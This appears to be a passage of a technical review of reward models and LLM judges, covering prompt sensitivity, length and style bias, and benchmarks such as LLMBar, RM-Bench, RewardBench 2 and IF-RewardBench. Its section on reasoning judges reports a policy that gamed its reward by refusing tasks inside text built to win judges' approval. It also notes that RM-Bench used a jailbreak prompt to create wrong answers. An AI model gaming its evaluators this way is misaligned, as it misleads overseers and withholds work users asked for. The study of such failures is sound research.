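But polish still affects the scores when the model compares two responses to the same prompt. The new comparisons can increase the credit for obeying, while the ordinary ones still train the model to reward polish. If training raised the credit for obeying from 0.6 to 2, the plain obedient response would score 2.4 and beat the polished disobedient one at 1.6. If the credit rose only to 1, the disobedient response would still win. So the cancellation gives the model a clean signal about the constraint but doesn't guarantee that the constraint will outweigh everything else.

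Ordinary training cancels anything that depends only on the prompt, but with the reversed comparison, a model could lower its loss by giving lower scores to every prompt with a length limit. The data counteracts this because the prompt with a limit wins in one half and loses in the other.

When Cai and colleagues trained models on only one half of the training data, accuracy on length instructions was between 33% and 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Models trained only on the half with preferred responses gave a response a lower score when a length limit was added to the prompt, even if the response met the limit.

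Even with both halves, a model could fit some of the labels without counting words, by lowering the scores of good responses and raising the scores of bad ones whenever a word limit is present. This is possible because any limit paired with a preferred response is one it breaks, and any limit paired with a rejected response is one it meets. A program could just as easily generate the missing combinations, which would remove this shortcut.

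### Results for length

To test for length bias, Cai and colleagues took response pairs from a held-out part of OpenAssistant, a set of human-rated conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, once so that the preferred response was shorter and once so that it was longer. A model that always picks the longer response would therefore score 50%.

| Base model | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
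|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

These are large gains, and a second test supports the explanation that length matters less to the response-conditioned model. When the researchers rewrote preferred responses at three lengths without changing their meaning, the ordinary model's scores rose with length, but the response-conditioned model's stayed nearly flat.

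It is less clear why comparisons about length limits should reduce length bias when the prompt has no limit. The researchers suggest that learning explicit limits gives the model a clearer representation of length. The additional loss also raises the preferred response's score under the original prompt and lowers the rejected one's, so some of the gain may come from reinforcing the ordinary labels.

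Cai and colleagues tested whether reward models can judge compliance with length instructions, using pairs in which both responses answered the question but only one kept to the stated limit. Ordinary reward models chose correctly about half the time, despite their strong bias toward length. Evidently, a model can reward length without checking it against a stated limit. Cai and colleagues report that their method made reward models better at this check and policies better at following length instructions.

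Policies trained with the response-conditioned reward model also wrote shorter answers. With a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, answers averaged 277 in length, compared with 597 with the ordinary reward model. Their win rate against the starting policy rose from 40% to 49%, which doesn't show that reinforcement learning improved on the starting policy. Applying the same idea directly in DPO gave a stronger result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose win rate rose from 43% to 64%.

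The researchers expect the approach to extend to other biases, but they have demonstrated it only for length. Length is convenient because a program can check which limits a response meets. A program could also check for required keywords, banned commas or a number of list items. For a constraint such as "write for a ten-year-old", a person or a language model would have to decide which prompt fits the response, and their judgment could bring generic quality back into the labels.

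### When the instruction doesn't decide the verdict

A judge can state the right criterion and still decide on another basis. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined reward models that write criteria for a prompt, choose the better response on each criterion, then choose an overall winner. They trained a model on worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning in different ways. The table shows each model's agreement with human feedback on the overall winner and on individual criteria.

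| Training | Overall winner | Individual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on the winner alone | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with supervision of each step | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding the model only for picking the correct winner made it better at picking winners but worse at judging the criteria meant to justify its choice. Chen and colleagues argue that the model learns to choose a winner first, perhaps from length or style, and then adjusts its verdicts on individual criteria to fit, which would make the written evaluation a rationalization. DeepSeek-GRM's training reward also doesn't check whether the written reasoning is correct. Neither does RewardAnything's training, but it is less exposed to this problem because its labels depend on the stated principle.

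The remedy in the last row uses a separate model that is given one criterion at a time and is not shown the overall choice. During training, the reward model is rewarded for agreeing with it. Good reference criteria also guide what the reward model writes. Without the reward for individual verdicts, accuracy on them fell to 56.5%, so most of the gain came from checking each judgment separately. Even with full supervision, the reward model got about a third of the individual verdicts wrong. These numbers are somewhat uncertain because another language model converted the human feedback into criteria and matched them to the reward model's criteria.

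In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested instructions under much stronger optimization pressure in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They told their judges to consider first whether a response precisely carried out the user's instruction, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and to give very low scores to responses crafted to win a high score. The team used the large model gpt-oss-120b to produce labels under these rules, trained smaller judges on the labels, and then trained policies against the smaller judges.

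Policies trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning eventually received close to the maximum of 9 from those judges, while the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Written rubrics for each prompt improved a judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b but didn't prevent policies from exploiting the judge.

Training judges to reason first didn't solve the problem. Their policies scored highly with gpt-oss-120b as well, but one had learned to decline the task and surround its refusal with text that led judges to approve it. It did this in all 100 responses that the researchers inspected. A judge told to prioritize executing the instruction still gave these refusals near-top scores. The same policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

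These results limit what a developer can expect from SALMON's remedy of writing a new principle against each exploit. Even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target these policies' strategy, gpt-oss-120b failed to detect it. But the policies trained for up to 1,200 steps, mostly without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the results don't show that judges ignore their instructions when they compare ordinary responses.

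## Do reward models use the prompt? Evidence from swapped prompts

Several of the proposed fixes assume that a reward model's score depends too little on the prompt. Mao and colleagues found that the reward gap between two responses hardly changed when random prompts replaced the real one. *Poolwise* reports that a single response's score usually falls sharply when a wrong prompt replaces its own. These results are compatible, because a wrong prompt can lower both responses' scores by similar amounts and leave the gap between them almost unchanged.

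### Scoring each response under other prompts

The main test in *Poolwise* used 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, with two responses each. The researchers scored every response under its own prompt and then under several kinds of replacement:

- four random prompts from the same dataset
- the four most similar prompts, judged by shared words or by sentence embeddings
- four random prompts within 10% of the original's length
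- three related prompts, written by a language model, that ask for something else
- three paraphrases of the original
- one generic instruction, such as "Please respond."

The mismatch margin is the average drop in a response's score when its prompt is replaced with a wrong one, measured in standard deviations of the model's original scores. The match rate is the share of responses that score higher under their own prompt than under every replacement. With four replacements, guessing would give a match rate of 20%.

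| Reward model | Match rate, random prompts | Margin, random | Margin, most similar | Margin, related task | Average shift, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 99% | 3.65 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 3.60 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| DPA | 94% | 3.37 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.12 |
| URM | 99% | 3.25 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 99% | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
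| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 99% | 2.77 | 2.66 | 1.75 | 0.19 |
| Tulu 3 | 88% | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.14 |

Paraphrases barely changed the scores, so the models weren't reacting to just any change in wording. Prompts of matched length gave almost the same margins as random ones, which rules out prompt length as the explanation. Prompts from related tasks produced smaller margins for every model except Tulu 3, whose margin was small throughout.

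A prompt might also raise or lower the score of anything written under it. To check this, the researchers replaced each response with the fixed reply "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." If the original prompts raised the score of any response, they would still have won with this one. Against four random prompts, they won only 19% to 21% of the time, which is chance. Against the three related tasks, they won at chance for five models, but 43% and 47% of the time for DPA and the Llama-based Skywork model. For those two models, the replacement prompts themselves account for part of the related-task margin.

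The models also needed to see the prompts to tell which ones had received good answers. On the original HelpSteer data, a model's average score for a prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. With the generic instruction in place of the prompt, the correlation was never above 0.15.

The margins depend on correct formatting. Removing the marker that ends the response cut URM's margin from 3.25 to 0.28 and lowered the margins of three other models by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. A researcher who ran a swap test with the wrong format could easily conclude that a model ignores the prompt.

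### How the gap can stay the same

Suppose a reward model scores two responses 2.9 and 1.1 under their own prompt, and −0.3 and −2.1 under an unrelated one. Both scores fall by 3.2, so the gap between them stays at 1.8. The prompt appears to have a large effect if we measure each response's score separately, but no effect if we measure the gap.

When a system chooses among candidates for one prompt, only the gap between their scores matters, so the large margins in *Poolwise* don't resolve the concern Mao and colleagues raised.

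Other results suggest that gaps do change in many models. *Poolwise* measured how much the score rises with human-rated helpfulness among responses to the same prompt. For the Qwen3-8B Skywork model on HelpSteer, responses rated one standard deviation more helpful scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on average with their own prompt, but 0.15 lower with random prompts. The relationship also reversed for URM and the Llama-based Skywork model, and weakened by more than half for the other three large models. More helpful responses are probably more specific to their own prompt, so they fit an unrelated one worse.

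On HelpSteer2, the relationship weakened but didn't reverse, and for Tulu 3 it fell only from 0.30 to 0.23. Mao and colleagues studied one model on data from its own training set, so their result may not hold for most reward models. The math experiments by Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Swapping in wrong questions made best-of-n selection worse, which couldn't have happened if every candidate's score had fallen by the same amount.

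None of these tests shows whether the gap under a wrong prompt is correct, because when both responses fail completely, neither a gap of 1.8 nor a gap of zero is clearly a mistake.

### Detecting a wrong topic and detecting a broken constraint

An unrelated prompt is also an easy test. If the prompt asks for a pancake recipe and the response explains inflation, the mismatch is evident in nearly every sentence of the response. A violation of a two-sentence limit is harder to detect, because it depends on a few words in the prompt and requires counting the response's sentences.

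Margins shrink as the replacement gets closer to the original prompt. *Poolwise* includes a smaller test, with 170 to 199 prompts per condition, in which some replacements were narrower questions contained in the original. For these, the six large models had margins of 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 to 3.8 for random prompts in the same test, and 69% to 79% of responses scored higher with the original prompt. When the replacement was a broader question that included the original, the margins were similar, but 90% to 95% of responses scored higher with the original.

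The broader question is closer to a test of adherence, because the response now answers only part of it. But leaving out part of a topic is easier to detect than exceeding a word limit. The broader question may also lower the score of any response, as the fixed-reply control suggests for two of the models.

*RMGAP* makes the right answer depend on subtler differences between prompts. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in features such as formality, conciseness and technical detail, and four prompts that each suit one of the responses. In one item about armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

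A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way for every prompt, so it would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time, however well it recognized generic quality. Four of the reward models in the table above got 63% to 70% of pairs right, although their match rates against random prompts were 88% to 99%. The best of the 24 models tested picked the right response out of four 49% of the time.

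These models clearly use the prompt, but much less reliably than you would expect from the match rates. Some of the errors may be disputable, since language models wrote both the responses and the prompts, and people inspected only a fifth of the items. There is a similar difference in RewardBench 2, where the Qwen3-8B Skywork model scores 96% on staying on topic but only 49% on precise instructions.

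### The offset that pairwise training leaves undetermined

As explained earlier, the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same if all scores for a prompt $x$ shift by the same amount, $c(x)$. This also complicates comparing one response's scores under two prompts. Moving the response from prompt $x$ to prompt $x'$ lowers its score by an extra $c(x)-c(x')$, which has nothing to do with how well it fits either prompt.

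These differences average out when the replacements are random prompts from the same dataset, but they can matter when the replacements differ systematically from the originals. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a Skywork model scored responses written for a "white" version of a prompt 0.33 points higher under that version than under the "black" version. Responses written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" one, by 0.15 points. The average of these two gaps, 0.24 points, is an offset in favor of the "white" prompt. Half the difference between them is the 0.09-point bonus mentioned earlier.

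Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the offset can also affect rankings. A reward model takes the prompt and response as one text, so it may associate part of the offset with the usual response format for that kind of prompt. If requests for academic papers have a high offset and every response to them in the training data is a paper, the model may learn to give papers higher scores. During reinforcement learning, a paper could then outscore a brief even when the user wanted a brief.

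In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article (−3.01) higher than an advertisement (−3.15). Wang and colleagues added an output that predicts the average score from the prompt alone, trained it together with the reward model, and subtracted its prediction from the score. The advertisement then scored higher, at −4.19 against −5.76 for the article. The subtraction can't have reversed the ranking, because it is the same for both responses, so the change must have come from training. The example is therefore weak evidence that the original problem was the part of the score that depends only on the prompt.

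The offset can also carry useful information. *Poolwise* subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, before selecting the top 30% of all HelpSteer responses. The subtraction didn't change how responses to the same prompt ranked, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

### What the training loss does to the margin

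One might expect a loss that determines the offset to make a reward model more sensitive to wrong prompts. *Poolwise* allows a partial test of this. It trained two small Qwen3 models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with six losses, five times each. None of the training data contained mismatched prompts.

| Training loss | Determines the offset? | Margin, 0.6B model | Margin, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
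| Bradley–Terry | No | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| Bradley–Terry, with the size of the rating gap | No | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Regression on the rating gap only | No | 2.30 | 2.38 |
| Regression on ratings | Yes | 2.51 | 2.75 |
| Regression, average ratings shuffled between pairs | Yes, wrongly | 2.20 | 2.91 |
| Regression on win or loss | Yes | 0.71 | 1.95 |

Regression on ratings gave larger margins than ordinary Bradley–Terry training, even when the two exchanged training settings. Information about how much better one response is seems to matter more than determining the offset, though results varied considerably between training runs. Both losses that use the size of the rating gap gave larger margins than ordinary Bradley–Terry training, although they leave the offset free. Regression on win or loss determines the offset but gave the smallest margins.

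Measuring margins in standard deviations exaggerates the difference between Bradley–Terry and regression. Bradley–Terry training let average scores vary more between prompts, which increases the standard deviation and makes the margin look smaller. If the 1.7B models' margins were measured against the spread among responses to the same prompt, they would be roughly 2.9 for Bradley–Terry and 3.4 for regression.

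A larger margin didn't mean more accurate choices, either. The Bradley–Terry models picked the preferred response 73% and 75% of the time, compared with 69% and 74% for regression on ratings. A developer who chose a training loss by mismatch margin alone could get a reward model that detects off-topic responses better without comparing answers more accurately.

### Changing one requirement

A more decisive test would keep the same two responses and change one requirement, so that the response that obeyed the original prompt breaks the new one. One prompt could ask for an explanation of inflation in two sentences and the other for one in at least five. With $y_1$ obeying $x_1$ and $y_2$ obeying $x_2$, the effect of the requirement is

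$$D=\big[r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_1,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x_2,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big].$$

Any offset for a prompt cancels within each bracket, and any generic quality of a response cancels between the two brackets. $y_1$ should win under $x_1$ and $y_2$ under $x_2$, whereas a comparison under an unrelated prompt has no right answer.

The test should report both $D$ and how often the winner changes. In the earlier reversed-instruction example, $D$ is 1.2, yet the polished response wins under both prompts. That pattern would mean the requirement affects the score, but too little to change the winner. If $D$ were near zero, the requirement would have little or no effect on the score.

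Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples with this structure. The examples are paired so that a change in context reverses which of two responses is better, so a model that ignores the context can't do better than chance. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context favors verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other favors discussion of the effect on the food industry.

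Pitis and colleagues found that existing models benefited from the added context but sometimes didn't fully use it. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on such reversals did better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, so this sensitivity can be taught. But the contexts mostly describe what a user cares about, and the data, which GPT-4 Turbo generated, were designed to make the right choice clear. Word limits, banned words and required formats would be a harder test.

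If current reward models reversed their ranking on nearly all such pairs, including pairs with kinds of constraints missing from their training data, the claim that they neglect the prompt would be hard to defend. If they often failed to reverse it, the claim would gain support, even for models that almost always identify a response's own prompt among random ones. The test should use several wordings of each prompt, because paraphrasing alone moved scores by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations in *Poolwise*, and shifts of that size could hide the effect of a small constraint.

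## Do reward models prefer the obedient answer to the polished one?

When a reward model scores a polished response that breaks an instruction above a plain one that follows it, either the violation barely lowered the score or the polish more than made up for it. A benchmark can distinguish these faults only if it controls the style of the responses.

### LLMBar: polished answers to the wrong instruction

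The test set by Zeng and colleagues, called LLMBar, contains 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. A "natural" set of 100 pairs comes from existing preference data, which the researchers filtered and edited until one response was objectively better. They built the other 319 pairs to mislead judges, using four strategies:

- **Neighbor (134 pairs).** These are the pairs described earlier, in which a weaker model answered the instruction and a stronger source answered a similar one. A program finds the similar instruction, along with its answer, in an existing dataset.
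- **GPTInst (92 pairs).** GPT-4 writes the similar instruction and ChatGPT answers it.
- **GPTOut (47 pairs).** GPT-4 receives the original instruction and tries to write a response that looks good but is unhelpful or incorrect.
- **Manual (46 pairs).** The researchers wrote these themselves.

ChatGPT then judged each automatically generated candidate pair eight times, using four prompts with the responses in both orders. The researchers dropped a pair if most verdicts were right, then checked the remaining pairs by hand. Expert annotators agreed on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs.

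The table shows results from 2023. The two reward models come from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for research on learning from feedback. The adversarial column is the unweighted average across the four strategies.

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | Neighbor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Reward model, human labels | 70.0% | 38.0% | 38.1% |
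| Reward model, AI labels | 68.0% | 31.1% | 17.9% |

A reward model that couldn't detect either adherence or polish would score about 50%. The model trained on AI labels scored 17.9% on Neighbor pairs, choosing the answer to the wrong instruction more than four times out of five. Weak detection alone can't produce a score that low, so some feature of the wrong answers must have increased their reward. The filtering probably exaggerates the effect, because it kept the pairs that ChatGPT had judged incorrectly, and a reward model trained on AI judgments may share ChatGPT's preferences.

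Some of GPT-4's errors came from what it prioritized when judging responses. Its accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 73.1% to 80.8% when the prompt included general rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first. Asking it to reason step by step under the same rules lowered accuracy to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning was often more biased toward the superficially better response.

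Newer models do much better. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 judges on the adversarial pairs. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 88.7% of the time, and the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which gives a single score, 88.1%. Small general-purpose judges still have trouble. *VERA* (2026), which proposes a way to improve such judges, reports 65% with 8 billion parameters, compared with 60% for the stronger baseline at that size, and 70% with 14 billion, compared with 57%.

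Developers have been able to tune for these pairs since 2024, when RewardBench included them in its Chat Hard category. Malik and colleagues found some indirect evidence of such tuning. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik's team had trained. The pairs also test for a fairly large failure. In the two biggest groups, the wrong response answers a different instruction, so a reward model can choose correctly without checking a word limit.

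### RM-Bench: wrong answers in a better style

RM-Bench controls style more tightly. Liu and colleagues built it with 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, math, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. For the knowledge questions, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then used a jailbreak prompt to insert factual errors. For math and code, they sampled many solutions and kept one right and one wrong.

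GPT-4o's responses are detailed and use Markdown formatting by default. The researchers had it rewrite each one without the formatting, then summarize the result. That gives three styles of the right response and three of the wrong one, or nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
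| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Guessing gives 50% in every cell. Normal accuracy shows whether a model can detect the error when style is equal. The difference between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style affects the choice.

| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
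| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| OffsetBias | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, but it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. A rough estimate using log odds suggests that style counted about as much as correctness for this model. When both answers had the same style, its 74.7% accuracy corresponds to log odds of 1.08 in favor of the right answer. A more elaborate style adds 1.01 when the right answer has it and subtracts 1.22 when the wrong answer does.

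One example shows both weak error detection and a preference for length. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A correct one-sentence answer scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

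Hard accuracy can be misleading without the other two columns. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, had the highest hard accuracy in the table because it tended to favor the plainer answer, right or wrong. Correcting for bias can have a similar effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods improved hard accuracy but consistently lowered easy accuracy. Some loss of easy accuracy is expected, because favoring style helps whenever the right answer also has the better style.

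The 2024 scores are out of date. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model reached 86.5% on the hard comparisons. Wizwand's *reward modeling* leaderboard lists a variant of it at 96% on RM-Bench.

But RM-Bench tests correctness rather than adherence. The wrong answer about the cat is on topic and attempts the task, and a reader who knows some physics could spot the error without seeing the prompt. The test also doesn't cover requests for a particular style, where a long answer in Markdown could break the instruction. A reward model with high hard accuracy can prefer a correct answer to a better-formatted wrong one, but it might still ignore a two-sentence limit when scoring responses.

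RM-Bench scores may predict how well policies trained with a reward model perform, though the evidence is thin. Across four reward models, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the trained policies' results on math, code and safety tasks (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21.

### RewardBench 2: one constraint, equal quality

RewardBench 2 has a category called Precise Instruction Following, which tests small, explicit constraints. Malik and colleagues made each of its 160 items by adding a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", to a real user's question. The constraints come from the taxonomy of IFBench, a benchmark of checkable instructions. A reward model scores four responses, only one of which meets the constraint, and passes if that response scores highest. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

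A program checks which responses meet the constraint. The researchers also checked by hand that meeting it hadn't made the response worse in other ways. They removed constraints that usually make responses worse, such as one requiring each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. Malik and colleagues kept quality roughly equal because it isn't clear in advance whether a poor response that meets a constraint is better than an excellent one that misses it. They also found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on, which is another reason to use a single source.

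The table compares this category with four others. Focus tests whether a response stays on topic, and its construction follows LLMBar. "Judge" marks language models that assess responses in words or ratings instead of producing a reward score directly.

| Model | Precise instructions | Focus | Factuality | Math | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 98.4% | 84.6% | 77.6% | 96.7% |
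| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 61.9% | 80.5% | 75.5% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 54.4% | 96.8% | 87.2% | 72.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 41.9% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 74.9% | 89.5% |
| QRM, Gemma-2-27B | 37.2% | 95.4% | 78.5% | 70.0% | 95.8% |

All 21 models that Malik and colleagues list as the best scored lower on precise instructions than on any of the other five categories. Overall averages don't show this weakness. Of the last two models in the table, QRM has the higher average, 76.7% against 76.5%, but it scores only 12 points above guessing on precise instructions. Five of the six categories, including this one, use the same one-in-four format, so the format can't explain why models score lower on precise instructions than on the other four.

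More of the usual data and larger models didn't fix the problem either. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models using 18 combinations of base model and preference data. The best model for each combination scored between 32% and 45% on precise instructions, and the 70-billion-parameter models did no better than the best small ones. With only 160 items, differences of a few points may be noise.

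These errors show that meeting a constraint often doesn't raise the score enough to outweigh small, accidental differences between responses. In the inflation example, the score might depend more on how one sentence is phrased than on whether there are two sentences or five. Because the responses are of similar quality, the errors don't show that models prefer polish.

At least for some judges, the cause seems to be how they compare responses. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, gave judges a written guide for each category of the benchmark. A language model drafted the guides after studying 100 cases with known answers, and they explain how to compare responses and what to prioritize. With its guide, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 45.0% to 76.1% on precise instructions, so it could evidently check many constraints it had previously overlooked. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose only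 from 30.0% to 42.8%.

These gains are encouraging, but the test used only 60 of the 160 items because the other 100 had already been studied. The guides may also rely on patterns specific to this benchmark, where exactly one of the four responses to each item follows the instructions.

RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results. Across 113 reward models, average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-n performance on seven other benchmarks, though the correlation was weaker for the constraint benchmark IFEval. In reinforcement learning, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored 72.9% on RewardBench 2 but raised a Tulu policy's score on a set of nine tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5. Reward models built on Tulu scored lower on RewardBench 2, at 50% to 69%, but raised the same policy to about 60. Malik and colleagues conclude that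 developers should copy a good reward model's recipe rather than use the model itself.

### IF-RewardBench: ranking responses by the constraints they meet

Real prompts often contain several constraints, many of which a program can't check. IF-RewardBench covers 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Some constraints come from earlier turns of a conversation or from a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. All the responses to a given instruction, usually seven or eight, come from the same language model.

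Two people judged whether each response met each constraint, except where a checking program already existed. Wen and colleagues then ranked one response above another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. With $j_{v,k}=1$ if response $v$ meets constraint $k$ and 0 otherwise, $v$ beats $u$ when

$$j_{v,k}\ge j_{u,k}\ \text{for all } k,\qquad j_{v,k}>j_{u,k}\ \text{for some } k.$$

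A response that meets the first two constraints ranks above one that meets only the first, but neither is ranked against one that meets only the third. This avoids having to decide which constraint matters more.

Annotators reviewed the resulting pairs and discarded 29%. They removed pairs in which the two responses differed greatly in style or writing quality, and those in which the less obedient response was better written. The remaining pairs are balanced for length, with the more obedient response being longer in 49% of them.

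This makes the labels cleaner but removes the conflict between obedience and polish. Like the precise-instruction items in RewardBench 2, the benchmark measures whether a judge can detect adherence when the responses differ in little else.

Judges can rank responses by comparing them overall or by checking each one against a list of constraints and counting how many it meets. Wen and colleagues score the ranking with Kendall's $\tau$. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random guessing averages 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

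| Judge | With a checklist | Overall comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model by Malik and colleagues | – | 0.124 |

A value of 0.133 means the Skywork model ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly. None of the dedicated reward models exceeded 0.2. All twelve general language models tested both ways did better with the checklist, which supports the argument for breaking a prompt into separate requirements.

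Even with a checklist, most judges missed many violations. Wen and colleagues report separate F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the constraints a response met and those it broke. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.84 on met constraints but only 0.25 on broken ones. Even the 0.84 is unimpressive, because the responses met 75% of all constraints and a judge that approved everything would score roughly 0.85.

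Accuracy also depended on the type of constraint. Judges did best on numbers and format, where the standard is explicit, and worst on style and "situation" constraints, such as writing for a particular audience or role. They also fell furthest behind people on those two types. Instructions with more constraints were harder to judge, as were responses from stronger models. Conditional instructions and those with several ordered steps were harder to judge than simple lists of requirements.

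Some of the errors involve conflicts between the system prompt and the user. About a fifth of the instructions with system prompts come from a dataset in which the two often disagree, and the benchmark gives the system prompt priority. On these items, the Skywork model's $\tau$ was −0.49 and DeepSeek-V3.2's was −0.47, so both mostly ranked the responses backwards. They probably rewarded obedience to the user. This can't explain all of the Skywork model's weakness, because its $\tau$ was only 0.153 on single-turn instructions.

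Wen and colleagues tested IF-RewardBench's practical value with best-of-8 selection, without training any policies. Fifteen judges chose among responses to 300 new instructions, and people measured what share of the constraints each chosen response met. IF-RewardBench scores predicted these results better than scores on older benchmarks did, perhaps partly because the same annotation procedure produced both sets of labels.

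The differences in selection were modest. With overall comparisons, the best judge's choices met 85.7% of constraints and the worst judge's met 79.6%. The Skywork model's choices met 81.7%. Checklists had clearly improved the rankings, but they led to worse selections for eight of the twelve judges tested both ways. This may be because counting satisfied constraints often produces ties for first place, whereas comparing every pair of responses gives a finer ranking.

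### The same models on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues also ran the same models on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and RewardBench 2's precise instructions. The last column gives $\tau$ for overall comparisons.

| Model | LLMBar, adversarial | Precise instructions | IF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 79.4% | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 68.1% | 0.288 |
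| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 64.4% | 0.133 |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.8% | 51.3% | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 38.1% | 0.129 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 71.8% | 34.4% | 0.040 |

The first four models score within two points of each other on LLMBar but differ by up to 28 points on precise instructions. A good LLMBar score is therefore weak evidence that a model can check a constraint. The LLMBar results do show that the best current reward models usually reject a polished answer to the wrong instruction, which the 2023 models did not.

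Whether reward models prefer obedience to polish is still an open question for small constraints. RewardBench 2 and IF-RewardBench compare responses that are roughly equal in polish, and many models already do poorly on them. If a model barely responds to a constraint in these comparisons, even a slight preference for polish could decide the outcome when one response is more polished. This is an inference, because neither benchmark pairs a plain response that meets a constraint with a polished one that breaks it. RM-Bench systematically sets style against substance, but only for correctness.

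### Do judges that write do better than models that only score?

On IF-RewardBench, the strongest general language models clearly beat the reward models that only return a score. Writing out a judgment doesn't by itself explain the gap, because RRM-32B and RM-R1, which were trained to reason about responses before choosing, scored only 0.072 and 0.052, below the much smaller Skywork model. General ability and reasoning seem to matter more. When Wen and colleagues turned off GLM-4.6's long reasoning, its $\tau$ with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284.

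The comparison also favored the general models. Their prompt told them to put instruction following first and to disregard length unless it affected instruction following. The Skywork model has no input for such guidance, so it received none. The general models were also given two responses side by side, while a scalar model scores each response alone. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) makes the same point about its own judge and says that the judge's RM-Bench results aren't directly comparable with scalar models' scores.

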